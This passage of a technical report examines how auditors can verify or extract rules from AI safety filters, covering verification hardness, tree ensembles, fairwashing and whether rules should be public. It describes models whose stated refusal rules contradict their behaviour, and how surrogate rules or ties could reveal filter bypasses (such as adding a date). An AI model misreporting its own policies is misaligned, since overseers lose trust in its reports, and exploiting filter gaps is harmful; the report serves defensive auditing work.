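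Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable for an idealised type of transformer that reads text of any length, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Real filters have a maximum input length and store numbers with limited precision. Either restriction makes the question decidable, but it remains hard. With a length limit, it is NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. With limited precision but no length limit, it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, a class proven to contain problems outside NP.

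### Proofs about one text and proofs about all texts

A filter that reads 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs, which is too many to test individually. A proof may still be possible, because a verifier can check a huge region of inputs in one step. But in a text model, each region it can check contains only small variations of a single text.

Suppose a verifier could prove that a filter keeps its verdict on a 20-token text when any one token is replaced by any other. The proof would cover about a million texts. Covering all 20-token texts would take about 10⁸⁸ such proofs, even if no two overlapped, and the filter would have to pass every one. Existing proofs guarantee less than this one-token proof would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they certify around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words.

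The safeNLP benchmark uses regions that correspond more closely to language. Each region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence's variants, which were made by altering its characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. The sentences come from two datasets, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Ladner and colleagues mention that such classifiers could screen inputs for larger language systems. The proof still concerns variants of only one sentence, and it starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into embeddings.

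### No exact statement to prove

A more basic obstacle is that many of the conditions an auditor cares about have no formal definition. To verify "if the input asks for instructions, the filter blocks it", the auditor needs a φ that defines which token sequences ask for instructions. Nobody has written one, and people would disagree about some of the cases. Without it, even a very powerful verifier has no exact statement to prove or refute.

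An auditor could substitute something a computer can evaluate, but each substitute changes the meaning of the rule:

- A list of words or phrases is exact, but it misses requests worded differently.
- A labelling model can define the predicate. The claim is then that the filter blocks every text to which the labelling model says "yes". The competition's new format for verification problems allows statements about several networks, so an auditor could write this down, but the proof would have to cover both models.
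- A readout of the filter's own activity, like J-Miner's variables, also has an exact definition, but the proof would be about the readout and not about what its name suggests.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried defining harm by example. They trained three toxicity filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran each on 10,000 toxic texts. For each filter, they recorded the activations just before the final step and drew boxes around them. That final step multiplies each activation xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds a constant b. If the box allows xⱼ to range from lⱼ to uⱼ, the lowest possible total is

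b + Σⱼ min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ).

If this lowest total is above the filter's threshold, the filter blocks everything in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even for the largest model.

Every box failed the test, whether the team used one large box or several smaller ones. A box can fail merely because it includes activations that no text produces, but here some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. An auditor could have found those misses by running the filter on the texts.

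A successful proof would also have covered only a narrow definition of toxicity. The box that defined it for the Llama filter contained the activations of only 23% of held-out toxic texts. The method also leaves out the transformer layers that produce the activations, and it can't turn a counterexample back into text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the method gives no guarantee for types of harm missing from the examples.

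### Networks designed for exact rules

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a network whose rules are easy to compute. NN2Rules extracts exact rules from ordinary ReLU networks, but only very small ones. The Truth Table Net, or TTnet, scales much further because its developers restricted the architecture before training. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues use TTnet to build rule-based models called TT-rules.

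A TTnet consists of many small units. Each one reads at most nine yes-or-no values and gives a yes-or-no answer, though it may do complicated arithmetic in between. The rules come out in four steps:

1. Run each unit on every combination of its inputs, at most 2⁹ = 512, and record the answers in a truth table.
2. Convert the table into a short DNF formula with the Quine-McCluskey method.
3. Insert the names of the features that the unit reads. The network applies the same unit to several groups of features, so one formula can produce several rules.
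4. Add up the weights of the rules that are true for each class. The class with the higher total wins.

A unit that read w, i, f and n would need only 16 runs. If it behaved like the invented filter, the result would be the same six-literal rule set. Mereani and Howe used this exhaustive approach on a whole network with 16 features. In a TTnet, the limit on inputs applies to each unit, so the whole network can have thousands of features.

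The method also shortens rules by treating impossible input combinations as don't-cares, such as a person being born in both the UK and the US.

Up to this point, the rules and the network give the same answers. An optional last step merges units whose answers are nearly always identical or opposite, which can change some decisions. On census incomes, the don't-cares and the merging together reduced the total size of the rules from 909 to 673 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%. An auditor who wants a proof needs to either stop before the merging or ask the operator to deploy the merged version.

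Benamira and colleagues compared a large and a small version of their rule-based method with others, including GL, a generalised linear model built from rules. A model's size is the combined size of all its rules.

| Dataset | Large TT-rules: accuracy, rules, size | Small TT-rules: accuracy, rules, size | GL: accuracy, rules, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (Compas) | 68.7%, 42, 4,893 | 66.4%, 13, 155 | 68.5%, 16, 20 |
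| Census incomes (Adult) | 85.1%, 288, 22,896 | 84.2%, 130, 673 | 85.2%, 16, 23 |
| Home credit (HELOC) | 73.3%, 807, 103,763 | 72.7%, 82, 574 | 73.2%, 104, 104 |

The restricted architecture lost little accuracy on most of these tasks. A conventional neural network was no better at ranking people by likely income, though it was more accurate on hospital records of diabetes patients (60.3% versus 58.4%). But GL matched the large version's accuracy with far smaller rules. The case for TT-rules is stronger on large problems. GL and RIPPER failed to produce a result on two genetic datasets with more than 20,000 features each, while TT-rules did so with 1,064 rules for one and 9,472 for the other. Its error on the first was 0.029, compared with 0.028 for a conventional network, and its accuracy on the second was 83.48%, about 11 points higher than a conventional network's.

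For an auditor, the main benefit is that, without the merging, a proof about the rules is also a proof about the network.

However, a rule that adds a point towards "block" isn't sound in the sense an auditor needs, because the decision depends on the total from all the rules, and the others may outweigh it. To prove that w AND i AND NOT n always leads to a block, the auditor would have to show that no combination of the remaining features can change the decision. A SAT solver can attempt this, since every unit is a Boolean formula and TTnet was designed for formal verification, but the problem is still hard in the worst case.

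The operator also has to train the filter as a TTnet from the start, because the method can't extract exact rules from a guard model already in use. The tests of TT-rules used tabular data, where features such as age and years of education are already given. A text filter built this way would still need another model to decide whether an input "asks for instructions", and the proof wouldn't cover that model's decision.

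## Can extracted rules be proved correct for an ensemble?

Like TTnets, ensembles of decision trees add up points from many rules. In a random forest, many trees vote on each input, with equal or unequal weights. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree compensates for the earlier trees' errors, and every leaf adds a positive or negative weight to one class's score. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest total. A solver can represent a tree exactly with yes-or-no variables, so proofs about these ensembles are more practical than proofs about neural networks.

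### Every path is a rule

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, add this number to the score". The invented weapons filter blocks when 3w + 3i + f − n > 5.5, and four trees with one test each can make the same decisions. One tree adds 3 for a named weapon, another adds 3 for a request for instructions, a third adds 1 for a fictional frame, and the fourth subtracts 1 for a news context. Each path describes its tree exactly, but no single path guarantees a block, because it adds at most 3 and a block requires more than 5.5.

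In a single decision tree, the path an input follows is a direct reason for the decision. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) points out that a random forest has no such reason, because its decision comes from a vote.

An auditor who wants a short list might keep only the paths with the largest weights. In the example, keeping the trees for w and i gives the rule w AND i, which wrongly covers 28 allowed news items in the sample. *RuleExplorer* (2024) reports that reduced rule sets often lose fidelity and leave out rare rules that matter in practice, and it arranges tens of thousands of rules in a hierarchy instead of discarding most.

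An exact list exists. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) explains that an ensemble is equivalent to one large tree, whose leaves are the combinations of one leaf from each small tree. The four trees in the example have 16 combinations, one for each row of the truth table. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are up to 16¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰, although many would have contradictory conditions.

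### Proving an explanation of one decision

An auditor can avoid listing these combinations by examining one decision at a time. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take. In formula simplification terms, it is a prime implicant that the input satisfies.

A deletion algorithm finds one such explanation:

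1. Fix every feature at the input's value.
2. Release one feature and search for an input that keeps all the fixed values but gets a different decision.
3. If the search finds one, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Repeat until every feature has had a turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

The number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of features, but each search can be hard. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, gave the searches to a MaxSAT solver. Each leaf has a variable that is true if the input reaches it. Hard clauses describe the trees and hold the fixed features in place. Soft clauses carry the leaf weights, so that the solver maximises

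(total for a rival class) − (total for the current class).

If the maximum is below zero, the ensemble cannot predict the rival class. The solver repeats this check for each rival class, but a filter that only blocks or allows has just one.

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, give an example based on a well-known dataset of iris flowers, which has three species and four measurements. In a rule ensemble, the training algorithm learns weighted rules directly instead of building trees. With weights rounded to two decimal places, the starting scores are −0.31 for setosa, −0.30 for versicolor and −0.38 for virginica. The rules then adjust them:

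- If petal length is at most 2.45, add 0.38 to setosa and subtract 0.21 from versicolor.
- If petal length is above 2.45, subtract 0.20 from setosa.
- If petal width is above 1.75, add 0.66 to virginica.
- If petal length is above 5.05 and sepal width is above 2.75, subtract 0.20 from versicolor.

A flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2 scores 0.07 for setosa, −0.38 for virginica and −0.51 for versicolor, so the answer is setosa. The deletion algorithm goes through its four measurements:

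| Feature released | Result of the search | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | No rival can overtake setosa | Leave free |
| Sepal width | No rival can overtake setosa | Leave free |
| Petal length | At length 3, versicolor scores −0.30 and setosa −0.51 | Fix again |
| Petal width | At width 2, virginica scores 0.28 and setosa 0.07 | Fix again |

The explanation is petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Hu and colleagues state that petal length alone is enough, which is true of a tree ensemble they trained on the same data. It is not enough for the rule ensemble under their own weights, rounded or not, because a large petal width changes the answer to virginica.

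An explanation can be correct even when the decision is close. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes another iris ensemble in which a petal length of 1.4 guarantees setosa, with a score of 0.72. Changing other measurements can raise versicolor's score from −0.40 to 0.64, which is nearly enough to change the prediction. An abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the confidence (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026), so an auditor has to prove the explanations again if an operator changes a filter's threshold.

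### How long the proofs take

Hu and colleagues also tested larger ensembles on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. They trained seven tree ensembles and six rule ensembles, each with about 10,000 to 20,000 distinct paths or rules and at least 95% test accuracy. They then tried to explain each ensemble's decisions on 100 random images.

They compared MaxSAT with a new method that uses a SAT solver. The deletion algorithm only has to check whether a rival class's total score can equal or exceed the predicted class's, so it doesn't need the rival's highest possible score. The new method writes this condition as an inequality and uses the solver to check whether any input satisfies it. The inequality needs whole-number weights, so they rounded the original weights to one or two decimal places and multiplied them by 10 or 100.

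| Classifier and method | Test accuracy | Average time | Explanations finished within two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles, MaxSAT | 95.7% to 97.0% | 3,773 seconds | 679 of 700 |
| Tree ensembles, SAT, one decimal place | 95.7% to 96.9% | 144 seconds | 699 of 700 |
| Rule ensembles, MaxSAT | 95.0% to 95.8% | 3,286 seconds | 532 of 600 |
| Rule ensembles, SAT, two decimal places | 95.0% to 95.9% | 1,064 seconds | 585 of 600 |
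| Rule ensembles, SAT, one decimal place | 90.3% to 93.5% | 24 seconds | 600 of 600 |

For rule ensembles, the new method took about 1,000 seconds per explanation with the more accurate models and about 25 seconds with the less accurate ones. Much of the speed comes from rounding, although Hu and colleagues emphasise the advantage of rule ensembles. Tree ensembles rounded to one decimal place were more accurate than the two-decimal rule ensembles and about seven times as fast to explain. With two decimal places, only 131 of 700 explanations for the tree ensembles finished.

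As with merged TTnet rules, a proof about rounded weights applies only if the operator deploys the rounded version.

Smaller ensembles are much easier to explain. On 21 tabular datasets, MaxSAT averaged 0.72 seconds per explanation for tree ensembles and 0.09 seconds for rule ensembles. A tree-based filter with a few dozen predicates would probably be closer to these cases than to MNIST.

Like neural network verifiers, explanation software can contain bugs. The developers of PyXAI, a program that computes these explanations, confirm in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* that it mishandled tied votes in random forests and sometimes gave incorrect explanations. They fixed the bug but attribute many other reported errors to a difference in definitions.

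### What makes an ensemble hard to explain

Three trees can represent the running example's rule set. One votes to block if w AND i AND NOT n, another votes to block if w AND i AND f, and the third always votes to block. The majority then votes to block whenever at least one of the two terms is true. Izza and colleagues use the same construction to turn any DNF formula with N terms into a forest, adding N − 1 trees that always vote to block. Checking an abductive explanation for a random forest is therefore at least as hard as checking a prime implicant of a DNF formula.

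Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied which properties of an ensemble cause the difficulty. They found that checking whether a set of feature values guarantees a decision takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, because a program can go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations. Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty if their number can grow, so the team recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

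The check is hard in the worst case even for an ensemble of two linear models, if each model casts a vote. If an operator adds their scores instead, the sum is also linear and the check is easy. Developers who want a filter they can verify should therefore consider how its members' outputs are combined as well as how simple each member is.

### From one decision to all of them

One decision can have several abductive explanations. For example, an input to the weapons filter might name a weapon (w), ask for instructions (i) and have a fictional frame (f) but no news context (NOT n). If the algorithm releases f before n, the explanation is w AND i AND NOT n. If it releases n first, the explanation is w AND i AND f. Both are correct, but an auditor who saw only the first might think the fictional frame never matters.

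The number of explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose 21 trees each check for a different warning sign and the majority decides. For an input with all 21 signs, any 11 of them guarantee a block but no set of 10 does, so that one decision has 352,716 abductive explanations.

With numerical features, an explanation may also be very narrow. The iris explanation covers only flowers with a petal length of exactly 1.4 and a petal width of exactly 0.2. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) describes how to replace each value with as wide a range as possible without losing the guarantee. This gives a more useful rule: the answer is setosa if petal length is at most 2.45 and petal width is at most 1.75. The rule is sound, and for this small ensemble it is also complete, because no other flower gets the answer setosa.

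An auditor of a larger tree ensemble could build a complete rule set in stages. A solver would look for an input that the ensemble blocks and no existing rule covers. The auditor would explain that block, add the widened explanation as a rule and search again. Once the solver proved that no such input remained, the rule set would be sound and complete. The solver would answer the equivalence queries that nobody can answer for a large neural filter. However, the rule set could become exponentially long before the search ended.

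*A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2026) uses proved rules to correct a simple decision tree until it agrees with a boosted ensemble on a test set. In the paper's example, the ensemble approves a loan only if the applicant earns more than $30,000 and has a permanent job, but the simple tree also approves some applicants who earn between $20,000 and $30,000. When the method finds one of these applicants, it proves that a salary of $30,000 or less is enough for the ensemble to refuse. It then adds that rule to the tree, which corrects the tree's decisions for every applicant in that range.

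To save time, the method uses the tree-specific explanations from *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard et al., 2023). These are sound and take polynomial time to compute, but they can contain unnecessary conditions. Each correction makes the tree agree with the ensemble on more inputs without introducing new disagreements, which retraining the tree on extra examples does not guarantee.

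The corrected trees varied greatly in size. On data about reoffending, the corrected tree matched the ensemble on every test input with 465 nodes, fewer than half of the 1,022 it started with. On data about whether chemicals biodegrade, it grew from 183 nodes to 76,331 to match the ensemble on only about 316 test inputs. Retraining on the same data produced a 339-node tree with 90.85% fidelity. An auditor could read much of the smaller tree, but the larger one would mainly be useful for processing by computer.

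### Short summaries without a proof

Other methods accept some disagreement with the ensemble in return for a short summary. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) extracts rules from tree paths and warns that their outcomes may be unreliable because they often come from only part of the training data. An auditor would need to test each path against the whole ensemble before treating it as a rule for "block".

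*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses integer programming to select rules from an ensemble. On one dataset, the selected rules formed a complete decision tree, so an auditor could find the prediction for any input by following one path. SIRUS, an earlier method, tended to select more single-condition rules. Its rules also have an "else" value for inputs that don't meet the condition, so a reader has to combine the rules to find the prediction. This makes it harder to predict a decision than with a selected tree, although single conditions are easier to read.

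Solvers can also help produce approximate summaries. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) combines logical simplification with sampling, and uses MaxSAT to compute a simplified description of each class. *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) builds decision sets from proved explanations of boosted trees. These decision sets were more accurate on the original task than those of leading rule learners, with explanations of similar size.

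### Safety filters that vote

An operator can also combine several complete safety filters. Suppose that three filters vote and an auditor has a rule set for each, called R₁, R₂ and R₃. If the system blocks when at least two filters do, the combined rules are

(R₁ AND R₂) OR (R₁ AND R₃) OR (R₂ AND R₃).

To write this in DNF, the auditor has to join every term in one rule set to every term in another. If each rule set has 20 terms, each pair gives 400 terms and the three pairs give 1,200. Other voting rules lead to very different totals:

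| The system blocks when | Maximum number of terms before simplification |
|---|---|
| At least one of three filters blocks | 60 |
| At least two of three filters block | 1,200 |
| All three filters block | 8,000 |
| At least three of five filters block | 80,000 |

Simplification would remove contradictory and redundant terms, but the auditor may not need to expand the formula. The three original rule sets contain only 60 terms, and the rule for combining them is that at least two must predict a block. To explain a block, the auditor can cite one matching term from each of two filters.

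Small errors in the separate rule sets can add up. If each of the three surrogates disagrees with its filter on 5% of inputs, the combined rules can disagree with the system on up to 15%. The disagreement reaches 15% when the surrogates make their mistakes on different inputs and the other two filters always split on those inputs, so that each mistake decides the vote.

The limit is lower if the filters usually agree. When all three give the same verdict, the combined rules can be wrong only if at least two surrogates are wrong on the same input. If the filters disagree on 1% of inputs, the combined rules can be wrong on at most 8%. The best estimate of the error rate comes from comparing the combined rules with the whole system's decisions on a fresh sample.

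Soundness and completeness carry over to the ensemble better than fidelity does. If all three rule sets are sound, the majority rules are also sound, because whenever two rule sets predict a block, both of their filters block. If all three are complete, the majority rules are also complete.

None of this works directly when a system averages scores, as Anthropic's does with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each component and the whole system would block above 0.5. If the probe scores 0.9 and the classifier 0.1, the average is 0.54 and the system blocks. If the probe scores 0.6 and the classifier 0.1, the average is 0.375 and the system allows. In both cases the probe alone would block and the classifier alone would allow, so rules that describe only their verdicts cannot predict the system's decision.

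Most members of current safety filters are neural networks. Bassan and colleagues note that an ensemble of neural networks can be efficiently rewritten as a single network, so proving something about the whole ensemble involves all the difficulties of verifying a neural network. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports no observable progress since 2019 in computing unrestricted abductive explanations for neural networks. Researchers have instead turned to explanations that hold only within some distance of the original input.

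A solver can still prove facts about how a system combines its members' outputs by treating each output as an unknown. For a majority vote, it can prove that the system blocks whenever two members block. For Anthropic's design, an auditor could prove that the system blocks an exchange only if the probe's score passes its threshold. The auditor would still have to study the probe to find out which exchanges pass.

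## Can accurate-looking rules mislead an auditor?

Most current filters contain neural networks, so an auditor will usually have a fidelity score instead of a proof that the rules match the filter. Many different rule sets can have the same high score, so an operator can pick the one that makes its filter look best, and a solver can return a misleading one by accident.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that expects an audit of a biased classifier and hands over a simple surrogate to explain it. Fairwashing means using such an explanation to create a false impression of fairness. The team measured unfairness as the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a given decision. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

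(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is one minus fidelity, and β sets how much weight the search puts on looking fair. At β = 0, the search is an ordinary one for a short and faithful rule list. LaundryML finds the best list with an exact solver, then forbids that list's conditions one at a time and solves again. In the experiments, it continued until it had 50 lists that a company could choose from.

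An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a filter receives equal numbers of messages in two dialects and blocks one dialect more often.

| | Blocked in dialect A | Blocked in dialect B | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 30% | 10% | 20 points | |
| Honest rules | 34% | 18% | 16 points | 90% |
| Manipulated rules | 20% | 20% | None | 90% |

The manipulated rules omit a third of the blocks in dialect A and add the same number of false blocks in dialect B. If both rule lists are the same length, they tie at β = 0, and the manipulated list wins at any higher β.

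Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on random forests trained on two public datasets. On the census income data, the classifier's gap between men and women was 0.13. The rule list they selected had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. A tool that ranks features by influence put gender second for the classifier and last for the rule list. On the reoffending data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 for the classifier to 0.080 for the rule list, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

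Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets and several kinds of classifier and surrogate. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the classifier's unfairness still matched its predictions on more than 81% of cases in the reoffending data and more than 90% in the other three datasets.

Fairwashing is even easier for a filter that blocks very little. An empty rule set has very high fidelity to such a filter, and it shows no gap between any two groups because it blocks nobody.

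### Detecting fairwashing

The two rule lists in the table have the same fidelity but make different errors. The honest rules cover 90% of the filter's blocks in each dialect, while the manipulated rules cover 67% in dialect A and 100% in dialect B. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., 2022) presents a test based on this difference. The test calculates the rates of hidden and invented blocks for each group and raises an alarm if the groups differ by more than a set limit.

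They also proved that some fairwashing is unavoidable. If the rules make errors at the same rates in both groups, the gap they show is the filter's real gap multiplied by

(share of blocks covered) − (share of allowed inputs wrongly covered).

For the honest rules, this gives 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points. So an imperfect summary can make a biased filter look slightly fairer even if nobody has tampered with the summary.

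A company that knows about the test can try to stay within its limit. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this for a classifier with a racial gap of 0.214 on the reoffending data. With the loosest limit they tried, the company could produce a surrogate with no gap. Halving the limit raised the smallest achievable gap to 0.107, so the company could still hide half the bias.

This test requires the filter's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has both can measure the filter's own gap between groups directly, which is simpler than using rules. Rules are more useful for finding patterns that nobody suspected, but in that case the auditor doesn't know which groups to compare.

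### Equal fidelity, different causes

Rules can also mislead without hiding any blocks. Suppose the auditor of the invented weapons filter adds a predicate d for "mentions a date". In the sample of 300 inputs, every input with a news or history context mentions a date, and no other input does. These two rules then make identical predictions on the sample:

- w AND i AND NOT n
- w AND i AND NOT d

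Each rule has three literals and two errors, so they have the same objective value at every λ. If the first is right, the filter makes an exception for news and history, but if the second is right, anyone can get weapon instructions past the filter by adding a date. A MaxSAT solver may return either one, and the choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of the predicates in the input file.

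The auditor could distinguish between the tied rules by sending the filter a news item without a date and an ordinary request with a date. But someone has to notice the tie first, and a solver that returns only one optimal solution doesn't reveal it.

An operator could also exploit a tie like this deliberately, using hard clauses to exclude an embarrassing predicate just as an auditor might use them to exclude a vague one. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did something similar, though not with MaxSAT. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then searched for rules that imitated it without mentioning either. They proved that such rules can have perfect fidelity, and explained that the danger arises when the forbidden features can be inferred from the remaining ones. In their user study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more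 likely to trust the classifier if they saw the misleading rules instead of the classifier itself.

### How many rule sets fit almost equally well?

Near ties also matter because a slightly different sample could reverse them. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports the number of near-optimal decision trees for a range of public datasets, including one tree for a bank's data, 22 for census incomes, 140,517 for electricity data and more than 3.5 million for a dataset called Jannis. The last count took almost 24 hours and 133 gigabytes of memory.

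In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) explored collections of up to 100 million rule sets. On the reoffending data, rule sets with accuracies between 56% and 65% varied greatly in how they treated different races and genders. That range is wide for models described as almost equally good, but they also show two rule sets with similar accuracy and very different racial gaps.

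Raw counts of near-optimal trees overstate how much the trees disagree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites such trees as DNF formulas and finds that a substantial number have identical logic. For example, two trees can test the same conditions in a different order. An auditor should therefore simplify competing rule sets before comparing them.

All these counts describe models that researchers fitted to ordinary labels, and fitting models to a filter's decisions might leave fewer or more alternatives. *J-Miner* gives one small example from a text classifier. On the comment about *Twilight*, its Boolean rule gives the same negative result as its scorecard. The rule doesn't weigh words against each other, and simply requires "bad" and "worse" to be absent for a positive result.

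### Asking a model for its own rules

An auditor could try to avoid this choice by asking a model for its rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how well four chat models' answers match their behaviour. It covered the models' own refusals, not separate safety filters.

For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked the models when they refuse, when they comply and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model classified each answer. An "absolute" rule allows no exceptions, a "conditional" rule lists some, and an "adaptive" rule also depends on framing. The judge labelled answers that were too vague to test "opaque". In fresh conversations, Mittal gave the models 450 harmful requests, thousands of rewordings of them, and some harmless requests that only look dangerous, which produced 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable responses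 that match the stated rule, averaged over categories.

| Model | Absolute rules, out of 45 | Consistency | Harmful requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

An absolute rule predicts a refusal every time, so its consistency is the same as its precision. Llama's absolute rules averaged only 21% consistency. DeepSeek's model had a rule that it always refuses religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism on request. o4-mini was the most consistent, but its score leaves out 13 categories for which it gave no testable policy. All four models had the same type of rule in only five categories.

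Parts of the design make the exact figures uncertain. When the hosting service's own content filter blocked a request, Mittal counted that as a refusal by the model, which could raise a model's score. The first classification stage searched for phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed refusals in other languages and counted them as compliance. Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the audited models, although it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 156 of its 180 classifications. All four models are also well behind those of late 2026.

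These problems probably don't explain gaps as large as Llama's or DeepSeek's. A model's description of its rules is best treated as a claim to test, whereas extracted rules are at least fitted to what the classifier did.

### Can an auditor rule out a misleading choice?

**If the auditor fits the rules,** the operator can't choose among rule sets but may still control the decisions the auditor sees. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that runs one model for auditors and another for the public. It proves that an auditor with access only to the company's audit interface can't detect this if the answers look fair. The revised paper cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

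The remedy is a second source of decisions that the company doesn't control, even an imperfect one. In a test on census data, the team had to infer gender from names, which they did with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, they detected manipulation 70% of the time. An auditor of a public chatbot could send the same requests from ordinary accounts. If the operator had altered a random 1% of the decisions shown to the auditor, 300 matched requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one altered decision, provided the filter is otherwise consistent.

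The auditor's choices also affect the result. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations of the form "you would have been accepted if this had been different". In one test, a provider claimed to pick the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first ten cases showed a discrepancy, and only eight of the first 100 did. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. For a rule audit, this would include fixing λ, the solver and the tie-breaking rule in advance.

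**The test inputs stay secret.** Secrecy stops an operator from tuning the rules to the test, but manipulated rules can pass without tuning. The rules in the dialect example would agree with the filter on about 90% of any fresh sample. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that fidelity was slightly lower on new people and hoped this might expose manipulation. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues found that surrogates fitted to one set of people generally had similar fidelity and unfairness on another set that the company had never seen. Secret inputs are more useful if the auditor scores each group separately.

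Reporting every near-optimal rule set is impractical because there can be millions, too many to read, and listing them all is computationally hard. Ciaperoni and colleagues offer a way to draw a nearly uniform sample of them. The 2021 fairwashing paper suggests reporting the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a company could hide a lot of unfairness by choosing a surrogate that looks fair.

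With MaxSAT, an auditor could ban each predicate in turn and see whether the optimal cost rises. In the example with dates, the cost at λ = 1 is 5. Banning n leaves it at 5 because d can take its place, so the auditor learns that the two can't be distinguished on this sample. Banning w raises the cost to at least 52. The check takes only one extra solver run per predicate.

Even a full list covers only the predicates and candidate rules that the auditor supplied. *ArborEnum* (2026) shows that a search can miss many near-optimal trees and some important features when numerical features are turned into a few coarse yes-or-no features. Ciaperoni and colleagues start from rules that cover a minimum number of examples, so rules for rare kinds of block may never appear.

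**The auditor publishes the disagreements with the rules.** This works well against the manipulated rules in the dialect example. A sample of 3,000 messages would contain about 300 disagreements. Nearly all of those in dialect A would be hidden blocks, and nearly all in dialect B would be invented ones. A reader could spot that pattern without knowing in advance that dialect mattered. But a reader couldn't use the list to tell n from d, because both rules disagree with the filter on the same two inputs. An auditor therefore needs to publish both the disagreements and the results of banning each predicate.

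### Should the rules be public?

Published rules may also help people who want to get around a filter. The disagreements could be more useful to them than the rules, since some are requests that the filter allows unexpectedly.

*J-Miner* acknowledges that explicit rules could help adversaries probe a safety classifier's boundaries. It responds that its rules approximate one version of a classifier on one distribution of inputs, and are not exact recipes for bypassing it. It adds that the rules let practitioners find misleading cues and other failures before deployment.

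The reply is only partly convincing. Approximate rules can still narrow the search for someone who needs only one input that works. Rules may also remain accurate after the classifier they describe is updated. In the 2021 fairwashing experiments, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to one classifier of census incomes had 93% to 95% fidelity to three others that used different algorithms. The developers' second point is stronger, but it supports giving the rules to the operator and the auditor, who can fix a gap before anyone else learns of it. Outsiders need to see the rules only if they have reason to doubt the operator or the auditor, and fairwashing is one such reason. A reasonable compromise would give independent reviewers everything immediately and delay publication of any rule or disagreement that points to an unfixed gap.

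## What changes if the safety filter is itself a rule set?

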